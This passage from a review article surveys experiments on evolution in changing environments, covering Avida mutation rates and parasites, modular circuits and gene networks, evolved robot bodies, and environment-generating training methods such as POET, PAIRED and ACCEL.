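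The lineage in the 30-generation regime carried information about both environments, though each organism suited only one. Kumawat and colleagues acknowledge that their strong trade-offs prevented generalists from evolving, and rough arithmetic may explain why. If the multipliers combine as they did in the 2003 experiment, a specialist runs at 2³ = 8 times the base speed in its own environment and at 0.8³, or about 0.5 times, in the other. An organism that performed all six functions would run at about 4.1 times the base speed in both. Over many switches, the generalist has the higher geometric mean speed, 4.1 against 2.0. But until the next switch the specialist reproduces about twice as fast, and the descendants of a single specialist could take over a full population of 22,500 in about 15 generations. With 30 generations between switches, generalists might die out before the environment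 changed in their favor. A lineage that can switch specialties by mutation runs at close to 8 times the base speed most of the time.

Kumawat and colleagues also placed their evolved genotypes in an environment with 127 new functions. When they held the mutation rate fixed, genotypes from all the regimes adapted about equally well. Genotypes that readapted quickly to familiar conditions had no advantage in unfamiliar ones, which agrees with the weak result for benign cycles.

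### Evolving the mutation rate

A lineage could also adapt faster, in new conditions as well as old ones, by mutating more, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether selection finds a good compromise. They first ran populations at 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations each, and the best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let organisms inherit their mutation rates with small random changes. Populations that started above the best rate evolved past it to much lower rates, and populations that started below it never came close. Their final fitness was many orders of magnitude lower than that of populations held at 4.6.

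Mutation rates can evolve too low for long-term adaptation because selection acts on the next few generations. When Clune and colleagues put organisms with the best long-term mutation rate in competition with identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. To find out when this short-term advantage dominates, they built artificial fitness landscapes, in which they could set the fitness of every genome directly. Evolved rates were close to the best one when each step towards higher fitness was itself an improvement, or nearly so, but far too low when a lineage had to pass through a long series of less fit genotypes to reach a better one. Periodically changing which functions were rewarded did not fix the problem in their standard Avida environment.

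Kumawat and colleagues got a more favourable result when they allowed mutation rates to evolve. Populations started with one error per thousand copied instructions. The rate stayed near that level in the 30-generation regime but fell below one per hundred thousand in constant environment A. In the environment with 127 new functions, genotypes from the 30-generation regime acquired a median of about 42, compared with 30 for the ancestor. A transplant experiment showed that the evolved mutation rates caused the differences between regimes. Giving these rates to organisms from the fixed-rate experiment reproduced the differences, and giving ancestral rates to organisms from the evolving-rate experiment removed them.

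A changing environment can make a lineage more adaptable in general by raising its mutation rate. Kumawat and colleagues also suggest that selection can optimise the rate when conditions fluctuate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Populations in the same regime that started at one error per ten thousand instructions ended at about two per ten thousand, so the two groups had not converged on a single rate. It seems safer to say that fluctuation stops selection from driving the rate as low as it does in constant conditions.

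How adaptable a genome appears also depends on the length of the experiment. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) compared a robust organism, for which 57% of mutations were harmful, with a fragile one, for which 89% were. They moved both to an environment with four additional rewarded functions. At a moderate mutation rate, the fragile organism's descendants adapted better for the first 500 updates, and the robust organism's did better after that. Across 62 organisms, the long-run advantage of robustness was small, and with 77 rewarded functions it was inconsistent.

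### Organisms that respond to their surroundings

The organisms in the experiment by Kumawat and colleagues could not sense which environment they were in, so only mutation could change what they did. A different kind of generalist would use the same genome to perform one function in environment A and another in B, an ability biologists call phenotypic plasticity.

*The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) measured how common phenotypic plasticity is among Avida genomes. The study sampled 512,000 genomes, 1,000 for each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine functions, and compared what each genome computed when it received different input numbers. Sometimes the same instructions produced the result of a different function because the numbers were different. In other cases, a conditional instruction compared two stored numbers and skipped or repeated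 part of the program, so the organism executed different code. Plasticity was widespread. Programs that executed longer sequences of instructions gave the environment more opportunities to change which code ran, but they also took longer to reproduce.

Fortuna sampled these genomes instead of evolving them under changing conditions, so the result describes the variation available to selection. Many genomes behave differently in different environments, but not necessarily appropriately. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007), in *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms*, provide more direct evidence that selection can produce a useful response. They exposed populations to a slowly diminishing resource and found that the shortage could promote adaptive sleep, even though competition also created pressure not to sleep. This behaviour is flexible, but over a much narrower range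 than "generalist" suggests.

### Sharing out limited resources

In the 2003 experiment, EQU multiplied an organism's speed by 32 whether one organism performed it or all 3,600 did. If each function instead draws on a limited resource, its value falls as more organisms perform it. For example, if 100 units of a resource arrive in each generation, fifty organisms sharing it get 2 units each, while an organism that is alone in using another resource gets all of it. Being rare is then an advantage, as it was for the wet-year specialist in a valley full of dry-year specialists.

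Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, describes how a single lineage in Avida diversifies into a community of distinct types, each adapted to its own niche. Olson (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, describes such communities as being in a dynamic steady state instead of at a fixed optimum. Limited resources thus produce variety across the community without requiring it in any single organism.

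### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Avida can also have parasites, but unlike Ray's, they do not arise by mutation. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into pathogens, or the reverse. Researchers have to introduce the parasites, so they can also run the same experiment without any.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared host populations that evolved with and without parasites. Hosts could feed by performing any of the nine logic functions, and harder functions earned no more than easier ones. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. Both hosts and parasites started out able to perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations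 with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

This partly answers the question that the 2003 experiment left open. A function helped these hosts if few of the current parasites shared it, so the parasites made new functions useful without any extra reward for intermediate functions. The experimenters still chose the nine functions and the rule for infection, but selection within the run determined which function was most useful at any moment.

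In principle, however, hosts could escape parasites without becoming more complex, for example by switching from NOT to NAND and back as parasites caught up. Zaman and colleagues propose that the parasites prevented this by keeping old functions while adding new ones. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, so a host could escape only by evolving a function that no common parasite performed, and most of the remaining functions were harder.

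To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran contests with one host and one parasite at a time. They picked a host mutant that resisted the parasite, then a parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. Without a diverse parasite population, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites. In another treatment, they filled the environment with parasites from halfway through an earlier run and prevented them from evolving further. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites but much less complex than coevolving ones. Replaying the whole history of an earlier parasite population gave a similar result, but this comparison is less reliable because 30 of the host populations drove the replayed parasites extinct. The non-evolving parasites rarely died out, so they provide better evidence that hosts and parasites have to respond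 to each other for complexity to rise as far as it did.

Coevolution also made hosts more evolvable. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. This resembles the effect of regular switching between two environments, except that here the hosts needed access to functions that parasites were not yet targeting.

Parasites raised the level at which host complexity settled, but did not keep it rising indefinitely. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that performed only EQU, complexity fell at first as hosts escaped parasites by switching to easier functions, then levelled off at about the level it had reached in runs that started with simpler hosts.

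In these runs the parasites became generalists and the hosts remained specialists, although both faced opponents that kept changing. A parasite that gained a function could infect more kinds of host. A host needed only one function to feed, and each additional function exposed it to more parasites. Most hosts therefore performed a single function throughout, even as that function became harder.

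## Evolution of networks and robot bodies under changing tasks

Avida lineages that lived through repeated switches between two environments recovered familiar functions quickly but had no clear advantage in new environments. One environment typically rewarded what the other ignored or penalised, so adapting to both gave a lineage little that would help in a third. Experiments on evolved circuits and gene networks have instead kept some parts of the task the same when the task changed, and populations in these experiments can become better at tasks they have never encountered.

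### Targets with shared parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits made of nand gates, which perform the same logic operation that Avida organisms use. A string of bits encoded each circuit's wiring. The target was a function of four inputs, and a circuit's fitness was the fraction of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right output. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, illustrate the work with this pair of targets:

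G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

For the inputs x = 1, y = 0, w = 1 and z = 1, the first XOR gives 1 and the second gives 0, so G₁ requires the output 0 and G₂ requires 1. The two targets disagree on 8 of the 16 inputs, so a perfect circuit for one scores only 50% on the other. But both require the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine the results. Kashtan and Alon called such targets "modularly varying goals". These goals are training objectives set by the experimenters, who change which function is rewarded over time.

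When the target stayed constant, the population typically evolved compact circuits that did not divide into separate parts, one of which used 10 gates. When the target switched between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations, circuits typically evolved three modules, or groups of gates that work nearly independently. Two modules computed the XORs, and after each switch, mutations rewired the third to combine their results for the new target. One of these circuits used 11 gates, slightly more than either target required. Under a constant target, even a population that starts with modular circuits soon loses them, because so many mutations connect modules that at least one almost always raises fitness.

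Switching also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations that an initially random population needed to reach a perfect solution. They compared a constant target with several schedules in which periods of selection for that target alternated with something else. For the hardest circuits, they found these speedups:

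| What alternated with the target | Speedup over a constant target |
|---|---|
| Targets with the same sub-problems | 95 ± 45 |
| A new random target at each switch | 45 ± 20 |
| No selection | 2.5 ± 2 |
| One random target, the same each time | below 1 (slower) |

Related targets helped most, but new random targets gave about half the benefit, and the two ranges overlap. Some of the speedup therefore does not come from shared parts. Kashtan and colleagues suggest that switching pushes populations off local maxima, which are designs that every small change makes worse. A stream of new random targets would presumably do that too. A single random target may have slowed evolution because it kept pulling the population back towards the same unrelated design. The 2009 paper's claim that random targets rarely speed up evolution is too strong for these circuits, though the paper also reports that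 random targets usually fail to produce modules.

Switching between related targets sped up evolution more on harder problems. The speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time evolution took with a constant target. If one target takes ten times as long as another when held constant, its speedup is about five times as large, so it takes about twice as long with switching.

### Why alternation favours modules

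The 2009 model shows how alternating between two targets can lead to a design that selection for either one alone would not favour. In its smallest version, the output is a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights a and b. Large weights carry a penalty proportional to a² + b², but the penalty is small compared with the benefit of a correct output.

Suppose the first target requires an output of 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Any weights with a + b = 1 will work, and the smallest overall are a = b = 0.5. This system is not modular, because the output depends on both inputs. Suppose the second target requires an output of 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1. Then a − b must equal 1, and the smallest weights overall are a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both targets, so the output depends on the first input alone. When the targets alternate, selection pulls the weights towards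 one line of solutions and then the other, until they settle near the point where the lines cross.

The model may also explain why alternation is faster. Under a constant target, the weights quickly reach the line of correct solutions, but then only a small penalty moves them along it towards the pair with the lowest penalty. When the targets alternate, the much stronger pressure for correct outputs moves the weights in both directions. The comparison with the circuits is loose, however, because the weights already give the right output when they reach the line, whereas finding a correct solution was the slow part of the circuit experiments.

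### Useful forms that selection never favoured

A population could adapt quickly to alternating targets just by storing the solution to each. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested whether it learns something more general. The title refers to a theory by the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who argue that organisms are built so that random mutations have a good chance of producing something useful. For example, many different mutations can change the concentration of a single growth factor in a bird's beak. The beak's tissues respond together, so a small genetic change produces a working beak of a different shape.

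Parter and colleagues evolved logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules. An RNA molecule is a chain that folds on itself, and each simulated molecule's fitness depended on how closely its folded shape matched a target. The main target was the cloverleaf shape of a natural RNA, and related targets replaced one of its closed loops with an open one. Some populations evolved under a constant target and others under targets that switched.

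After a few thousand generations, the populations with switching targets could adapt to a familiar target with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations that had evolved with a constant target needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to the same change. Parter and colleagues found that a few positions in the genome carried most of the information about which target was current. They call these positions "genetic triggers" because changing one could, for instance, turn an open loop into a closed one while leaving the rest of the molecule intact.

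Parter and colleagues then introduced targets that neither population had encountered. Some combined familiar parts in new ways, and others included an unfamiliar part, such as an AND where there had always been an XOR. The researchers mixed equal numbers from each population and let them compete under the new target. For new combinations, descendants of the population with switching targets took over in about 68% of the RNA runs and 75% of the circuit runs. For targets with an unfamiliar part, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA runs showed no significant difference. When the new target was a random function of the four inputs, the two populations were equally likely to take over.

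The circuits had therefore generalised, but only to functions that compute one result from x and y, another from w and z, and then combine the two. By a simple count, 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs have this form, or less than 1%. Given the no-free-lunch theorem, one would expect the advantage to be limited to related problems.

Parter and colleagues also tried switching between unrelated targets. Usually the population found no design that could adapt quickly to both. Occasionally two unrelated targets had solutions only a few mutations apart. The population then learned to switch between the two targets it had already faced, but it generally adapted very poorly to new ones.

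These circuits could generalise, but they usually contained more gates than the best circuits for a constant target. When Parter and colleagues stopped switching the target and added a slight pressure for smaller circuits, the ability to generalise declined within a few tens of generations.

### Overfitting to past environments

A machine learning model overfits when it memorises accidental details of its training examples, so it does well on those examples but worse on new ones. It underfits when it fails to capture even the patterns in the training examples. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* that evolution can fail in the same two ways, and that remedies from machine learning should therefore have counterparts in biology.

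Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a network of genes that regulate one another as an embryo develops into an adult. The adults were insect-like forms with four parts, such as antennae and forewings, and each part had two useful states. A family of eight forms combined these states in different ways. Selection favoured only three of the eight, one at a time. The researchers then froze the evolved network, started development from random gene activity, and recorded which adult forms appeared.

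The outcome depended on how long each target lasted. When the target switched every 2 generations, the network produced a single compromise form, which had the most common state of each part but matched none of the three targets. When the target switched every 4 million generations, in a run of 24 million, the network produced only the first target and could no longer adapt to the others. Both are cases of underfitting. When the target switched every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three forms that selection had never favoured. No switching rate led to a network that produced all eight forms.

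At a moderate rate of switching, the match to the whole family improved at first and then deteriorated, while the match to the three selected forms kept improving, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. Three examples were also too few to show the network every way that parts can combine. Two parts with two states each have four combinations, and three forms can show at most three of them, so some combinations will look impossible to the network only because they are missing from the examples.

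Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies for overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets only delayed it. A penalty that grew faster for strong connections between genes, and so favoured many weak ones, kept the network from getting worse but left it biased towards the forms it had already produced. A penalty that pushed all connections towards zero equally, and so eliminated many of them, worked best, with the network producing all eight forms and nothing else. In a further test with the evolved connections fixed, networks evolved with any of the three remedies adapted faster to the family's targets than networks evolved without one.

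This is an impressive result from three examples, but the problem suited the method because the parts of these insects varied independently. A network could drop the connections between them without losing anything. If a tail were useful only on an insect with wings, the network would need a connection between those parts, and too strong a penalty on connections could remove it. Even in this experiment, a penalty somewhat above the best level prevented the network from learning anything. The experiment shows that evolution can generalise when it has both related environments and a suitable bias, but neither is guaranteed in biology.

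### Modules from the cost of connections

Changing targets may not be necessary for modules to evolve if connection costs help networks generalise. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, propose that modules arise because selection favours networks with fewer connections, since biological connections take resources to build and maintain. This pressure acts immediately, whether or not the environment later changes.

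*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes the main test by Clune and colleagues, in which a network received eight pixels as input and had to recognise objects on the left and right sides before combining the results. Selection for performance alone produced networks without modules, and these adapted slowly to new environments. When selection also favoured low connection costs, the networks became significantly more modular and more evolvable. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) later found that networks also evolved a hierarchy, with modules made up of smaller modules, but only if there were connection costs, even when the task itself was hierarchical.

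These results seriously challenge the claim that modules require changing targets, and other experiments have found that changing targets do not always produce modules. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that they do so only at certain rates of change, and not in some types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) alternated the whole target of a gene network and found no increase in modularity under any settings tried. A variant in which only half the genes took part also produced no modules.

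Varied demands can also produce modules without the target switching over time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes networks that had to acquire new patterns of gene activity while keeping old ones, much as one genome has to build both skin and muscle. Modules helped because a mutation could then change one pattern without disrupting another. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) reports that modular logic circuits evolved when targets varied across space and there were local extinctions. In a uniform environment without extinctions, the circuits were not modular.

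The two accounts can reinforce each other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found that gene networks became more modular when selected for a second activity pattern in addition to their first, and that the increase was larger in networks with fewer connections. Connection costs seem the more widely applicable explanation for modules, since building and maintaining connections uses resources in any environment. But these costs help a network divide up a task only if the task can be divided, and the task that Clune and colleagues used had two separable halves.

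Evidence from nature is less direct. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) found that bacteria from more variable habitats tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. This fits the explanation that changing targets promote modularity, but a correlation cannot show that the variability caused the modules, or that the habitats varied by recombining the same sub-problems.

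Modular change is also hard to define outside a simulation. *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticizes work on modularly varying goals for never properly defining the term. This is a little unfair to the papers from 2008 and 2009, which give exact definitions for circuits and for systems of weighted inputs. But those definitions depend on knowing how the target function divides its inputs, which is rarely possible for a habitat.

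### Robot bodies

Researchers have evolved virtual bodies as well as networks since the computer artist Karl Sims evolved his creatures in the 1990s. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) studied how surroundings affect the complexity of bodies that evolve to move. They held the task constant and varied the environment only between runs, so no population faced changing conditions.

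They measured complexity with a formula from information theory. Selection for movement made bodies more complex over time than chance alone would explain. When they penalized complexity, bodies that evolved in complex environments became more complex than those from a simple environment. Like connection costs, the penalty favored simpler designs, so added complexity had to improve movement enough to outweigh it. The result suggests that a complicated body can be worthwhile in difficult surroundings.

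A robot's body can be more complex without being more general. *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* (2021) reports the criticism that a complexity score reveals little about recognisable traits, such as the number of limbs. In *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020) used a wider set of measures on simulated modular robots and found that environmental changes affected body, controller and behaviour to different degrees. These measurements show how environments shape robots, but to measure generality, researchers must test the robots on other tasks.

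In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), evolution shaped the bodies of simulated agents, and each agent learned to control its body. The researchers then used eight new tasks to test whether bodies evolved in more complex environments made learning easier. Four tasks required agility (patrolling, reaching a point, crossing obstacles and exploring). Two required stability, including one on an incline. The other two involved pushing a box up an incline and manipulating a ball.

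For every test, the agents learned a new controller from scratch, so differences in performance could come only from their bodies. A controller that had already learned to climb, for example, would have given its body an unfair advantage on an incline. The researchers found that more complex environments produced bodies that learned the new tasks better and faster. Evolution had thus favoured bodies that were useful beyond the conditions in which they evolved, which is a broader kind of competence than a circuit's ability to recombine familiar functions. The experiment also resembles biology more closely than most of the others, because evolution supplied the body and each individual had to learn how to use it.

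Still, the environments and the tests had a lot in common. All eight tasks required the agent to move itself or an object under the same simulated physics, so a body with good balance or useful limbs could help with many of them. Making an environment more complex can therefore both add variety and strengthen selection for traits that the test tasks require. The circuit experiments separated these effects by varying the target with and without shared parts. Shared parts made it easier to adapt to new targets of the same kind, whereas repeatedly switching to the same unrelated target made evolution slower than keeping the target fixed.

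## Algorithms that generate environments together with agents

In the experiments on circuits and robot bodies, researchers chose the targets and terrains. An algorithm can instead generate environments while agents learn in them. But an agent learns nothing from most random environments, because it either succeeds already or fails whatever it does. The algorithm must therefore keep finding environments of suitable difficulty as the agents improve.

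Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley proposed minimal criterion coevolution in 2017. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the algorithm evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. In a single run, the mazes kept becoming more complex and the networks kept solving them. But nothing rewards a network for solving a maze better than it already does. The algorithm also deletes any maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one could soon learn to solve it, so the mazes can become more complex only by drift.

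### POET

Wang and colleagues designed POET to keep problems that are slightly too hard. Its environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A neural network receives 24 numbers, including readings from ten rangefinders, and controls the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for tilting its body or straining its motors. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the trial. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. The courses differ only in layout (the stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness of the ground), and the reward rules stay the same.

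POET starts with one flat course and one random network, and then repeats three operations:

1. Mutate the courses. Once a course's walker scores at least 200, POET can make small random changes to the obstacles. It tests a walker on each new course and keeps only those where the score is between 50 and 300. A course that yields 20 is too hard, for example, but one that yields 120 can stay. Courses unlike earlier ones get priority, and the oldest course leaves when there are too many.
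2. Optimise each walker on its own course. The evolution strategies algorithm tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
3. Attempt transfers. POET periodically tests each walker on the other courses. If a visitor outscores the resident, either immediately or after one step of optimisation, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether evolution strategies alone could solve courses that POET had created and solved. They trained walkers from scratch on three of these courses, with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers moved forward and then froze in front of the first serious obstacle. One of them lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out. The optimisation got stuck because freezing avoids the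 penalty for falling, and small changes to the network usually make the score worse.

The second control was a curriculum, a sequence of courses that starts on flat ground and gradually adds obstacles until it matches the target course. Wang and colleagues graded target courses by how many of three thresholds they exceeded, one each for stump height, gap width and roughness. Agents trained on the curriculum often solved courses that exceeded one threshold but failed on those that exceeded two ("very challenging") or three ("extremely challenging").

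Both comparisons somewhat favour POET. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum was also allowed only as much optimisation as POET used along the line of ancestors that led to its solution. This excluded the optimisation POET used on all its other courses, although it was impossible to know beforehand which line would succeed.

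A third control avoids these problems by removing only transfers from POET. Wang and colleagues did three such runs, and none solved an extremely challenging course, whereas all three original runs did. In each original run, about half of roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded. Wang and colleagues later found that random variation in scores let some visitors in by luck, so this count probably overstates how useful transfers were and is much weaker evidence than the runs without them.

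One walker's history shows how transfers can help. On the flat course, the walker learned to shuffle forward in a kneeling position. At iteration 400, POET added small stumps to a copy of the course and placed a copy of the walker there. The copied walker often stumbled at first, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and developed a faster gait. With the same amount of computation, the kneeling gait reached a score of 309 and the standing gait 349. When Wang and colleagues left the kneeling walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it did not improve substantially.

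Standing up would have helped the walker on the flat course, but it did not learn to stand there. It learned on a course with stumps, where kneeling worked less well, and standing then improved its walking on the flat course. Similarly, in Avida, simpler functions made a harder one, EQU, reachable. In POET, however, random changes and a filter produced the useful intermediate problems, without an experimenter grading them.

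POET is weaker evidence that varied environments produce generalists. Each walker trains on one course at a time, and the algorithm produces a collection of walkers, each tied to a course. When Wang and colleagues tested walkers from a later run on the first 80 courses, the walkers tended to be specialists. A walker may carry skills from several earlier courses, as the standing walker did, but the algorithm never selects it for doing well on all of them. These experiments measure success by which courses the whole collection has solved, not by how one walker performs on courses held out from training.

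### Enhanced POET

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights, so it could eventually run out of new kinds of course. Wang and colleagues replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, which lets the terrain become more detailed.

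Enhanced POET also needed a new way to decide which courses were novel, since the old one compared the numbers describing them. The new measure compares how the walkers rank on each course. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. Two courses that produce nearly the same ranking count as similar, however different they look. With the original obstacles, this measure led to courses as diverse and difficult as before and required about 82% more computation, but it can be used in other domains without redesign.

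Enhanced POET also made transfers harder. To transfer to another environment, an agent has to beat the best of the current agent's five most recent scores there, both before and after one step of optimisation. With this rule, POET solved courses of the same diversity and difficulty using about 80% of the computation it needed with the earlier rule.

Wang and colleagues measured whether a run was still producing anything new by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for every walker so far and that some walker eventually solved. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because walkers needed longer to master harder courses. Wang and colleagues still expect the count to level off eventually, since this walker could physically cross only so many shapes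 of ground.

They also repeated the earlier controls with a second learning algorithm and 15 target courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. This time the curriculum gradually raised the terrain from flat to its full height. Direct optimisation solved none of the late courses, and both controls did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. It therefore seems fairly well established that POET finds solutions that more direct methods miss, at least for this walker.

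### Training one agent on levels with high regret

Researchers can train a single agent on many generated levels to produce a generalist. The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws the levels at random, but many of them will be too easy or impossible. Another method rewards a level generator for minimising the agent's return. This generator tends to produce impossible levels, because the agent is certain to fail them.

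Choosing levels by the agent's regret, the best possible return minus its own, offers a way around both problems. Suppose the generator can choose among three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding passage | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goal behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return chooses the level where the goal is walled off, while one that maximises regret chooses the level with the winding passage, where the agent has the most to gain. If the agent learns to minimise regret while the generator maximises it, they are playing a game that is at equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), an agent at equilibrium must be able to solve every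 solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions. Researchers have also studied regret as a protection against proxy goals.

The best possible return on a newly generated level is usually unknown. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and uses the antagonist's return in place of the best possible one. If the antagonist scores 0.7 on a level and the protagonist 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.5, and the generator learns to increase this difference. It gains nothing from an impossible level because both agents fail there. Once the protagonist has mastered simple levels, the generator has to produce more complex ones to keep the difference large.

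Prioritised level replay does without a trained generator. It creates levels at random, scores each one by how much the agent might learn from it, and keeps the high-scoring levels in a buffer for further training. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of replaying a level as

(1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C

where P_S is larger for levels with higher scores, P_C is larger for levels the agent has not visited recently, and ρ sets the balance between them. For example, if ρ is 0.1 and a neglected level has a P_S of 0.02 and a P_C of 0.3, the method replays it with a probability of 0.048. Old scores go out of date as the agent improves, so it has to revisit levels occasionally to find out whether they are still useful.

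A third method, ACCEL, adds mutation to level replay. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how ACCEL makes small edits to levels the agent has just trained on and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. It can begin with nearly empty mazes and build complicated ones through many edits. Like POET, ACCEL creates environments by mutating existing ones, but it trains a single agent to handle all of them.

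### Results on held-out levels

Test levels vary in how new they are to an agent. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) trained an agent on a limited number of generated levels in each of 16 games, then tested it on levels from the same generator. Other experiments test agents on levels that people designed, which may differ more from the training levels.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, PAIRED had better zero-shot performance in difficult new environments than domain randomisation or a generator that minimised return. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) tested ACCEL on human-designed mazes, with five training runs for each method and 100 trials on each maze. ACCEL did best, followed by level replay, and both outperformed PAIRED and domain randomisation.

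These results come closer to measuring generality than POET's do, because one agent faces many levels without further training. But the task in every maze is to reach the goal, so the results show how well an agent handles unfamiliar layouts, not whether it could do anything else in a maze.

Later comparisons were less favourable to these methods. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that most methods performed about equally well on a standard set of mazes designed by people. They also built JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots use distance sensors to navigate around obstacles. When several robots had to navigate at once, level replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation. An experimenter who compared a regret-based method only with training on a single maze might credit the choice of levels with a benefit that came from variety alone.

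### When regret cannot fall

The guarantee about solving every solvable level assumes that one agent can do well on all of them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) examines what happens when it can't. Suppose an agent enters a T-shaped maze and cannot see which arm leads to the goal. It scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. If the goal is on the left, the best policy is to go left, which earns 1. But an agent that doesn't know where the goal is can only guess, for an average of 0, so its regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it.

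If the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the agent can see what it needs to and the reward for reaching the goal is 0.9, their regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, which have higher regret. The agent stops improving on ordinary mazes even though it could learn to solve them. Beukman and colleagues call this "regret stagnation".

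The effect was clearest in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever to pull, and on others it has to guess, with rewards and penalties ten times as large. Level replay trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. The resulting agent guessed as well as possible but failed when the answer was visible. Its worst-case regret was still the same as that of an agent that pulled the correct lever whenever it could see it.

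Beukman and colleagues propose training in stages. Their method first minimises the agent's highest regret on any level, then sets the highest-regret levels aside and trains on levels that the agent can tell apart from them. In any situation that could have arisen on the earlier levels, the agent keeps the behaviour it learned there. In one test, simulated robots had to walk on some levels and guess a hidden action on others. On the walking levels, a four-legged robot trained this way scored 257 on average, compared with −50 for level replay.

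In these experiments, the researchers deliberately included levels whose regret could not be reduced, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In one of their tests, level replay trained the agent mostly on mazes where it was blindfolded, yet it still solved many of the ordinary test mazes. But hidden information is common outside such benchmarks, so stagnation could become more serious as researchers use richer environments and measure regret more accurately.

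### Estimates that do not track regret

A more immediate problem, according to Rutherford and colleagues, is that the usual estimates of regret are poor. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the return the agent currently expects on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. If it once scored 0.8 and now expects 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. But if the agent has always scored zero on a solvable level and expects a return of zero or more, the estimate is zero or negative, even though its true regret is large. The other common estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better the agent did than it predicted. Both depend on how accurate the agent's predictions are.

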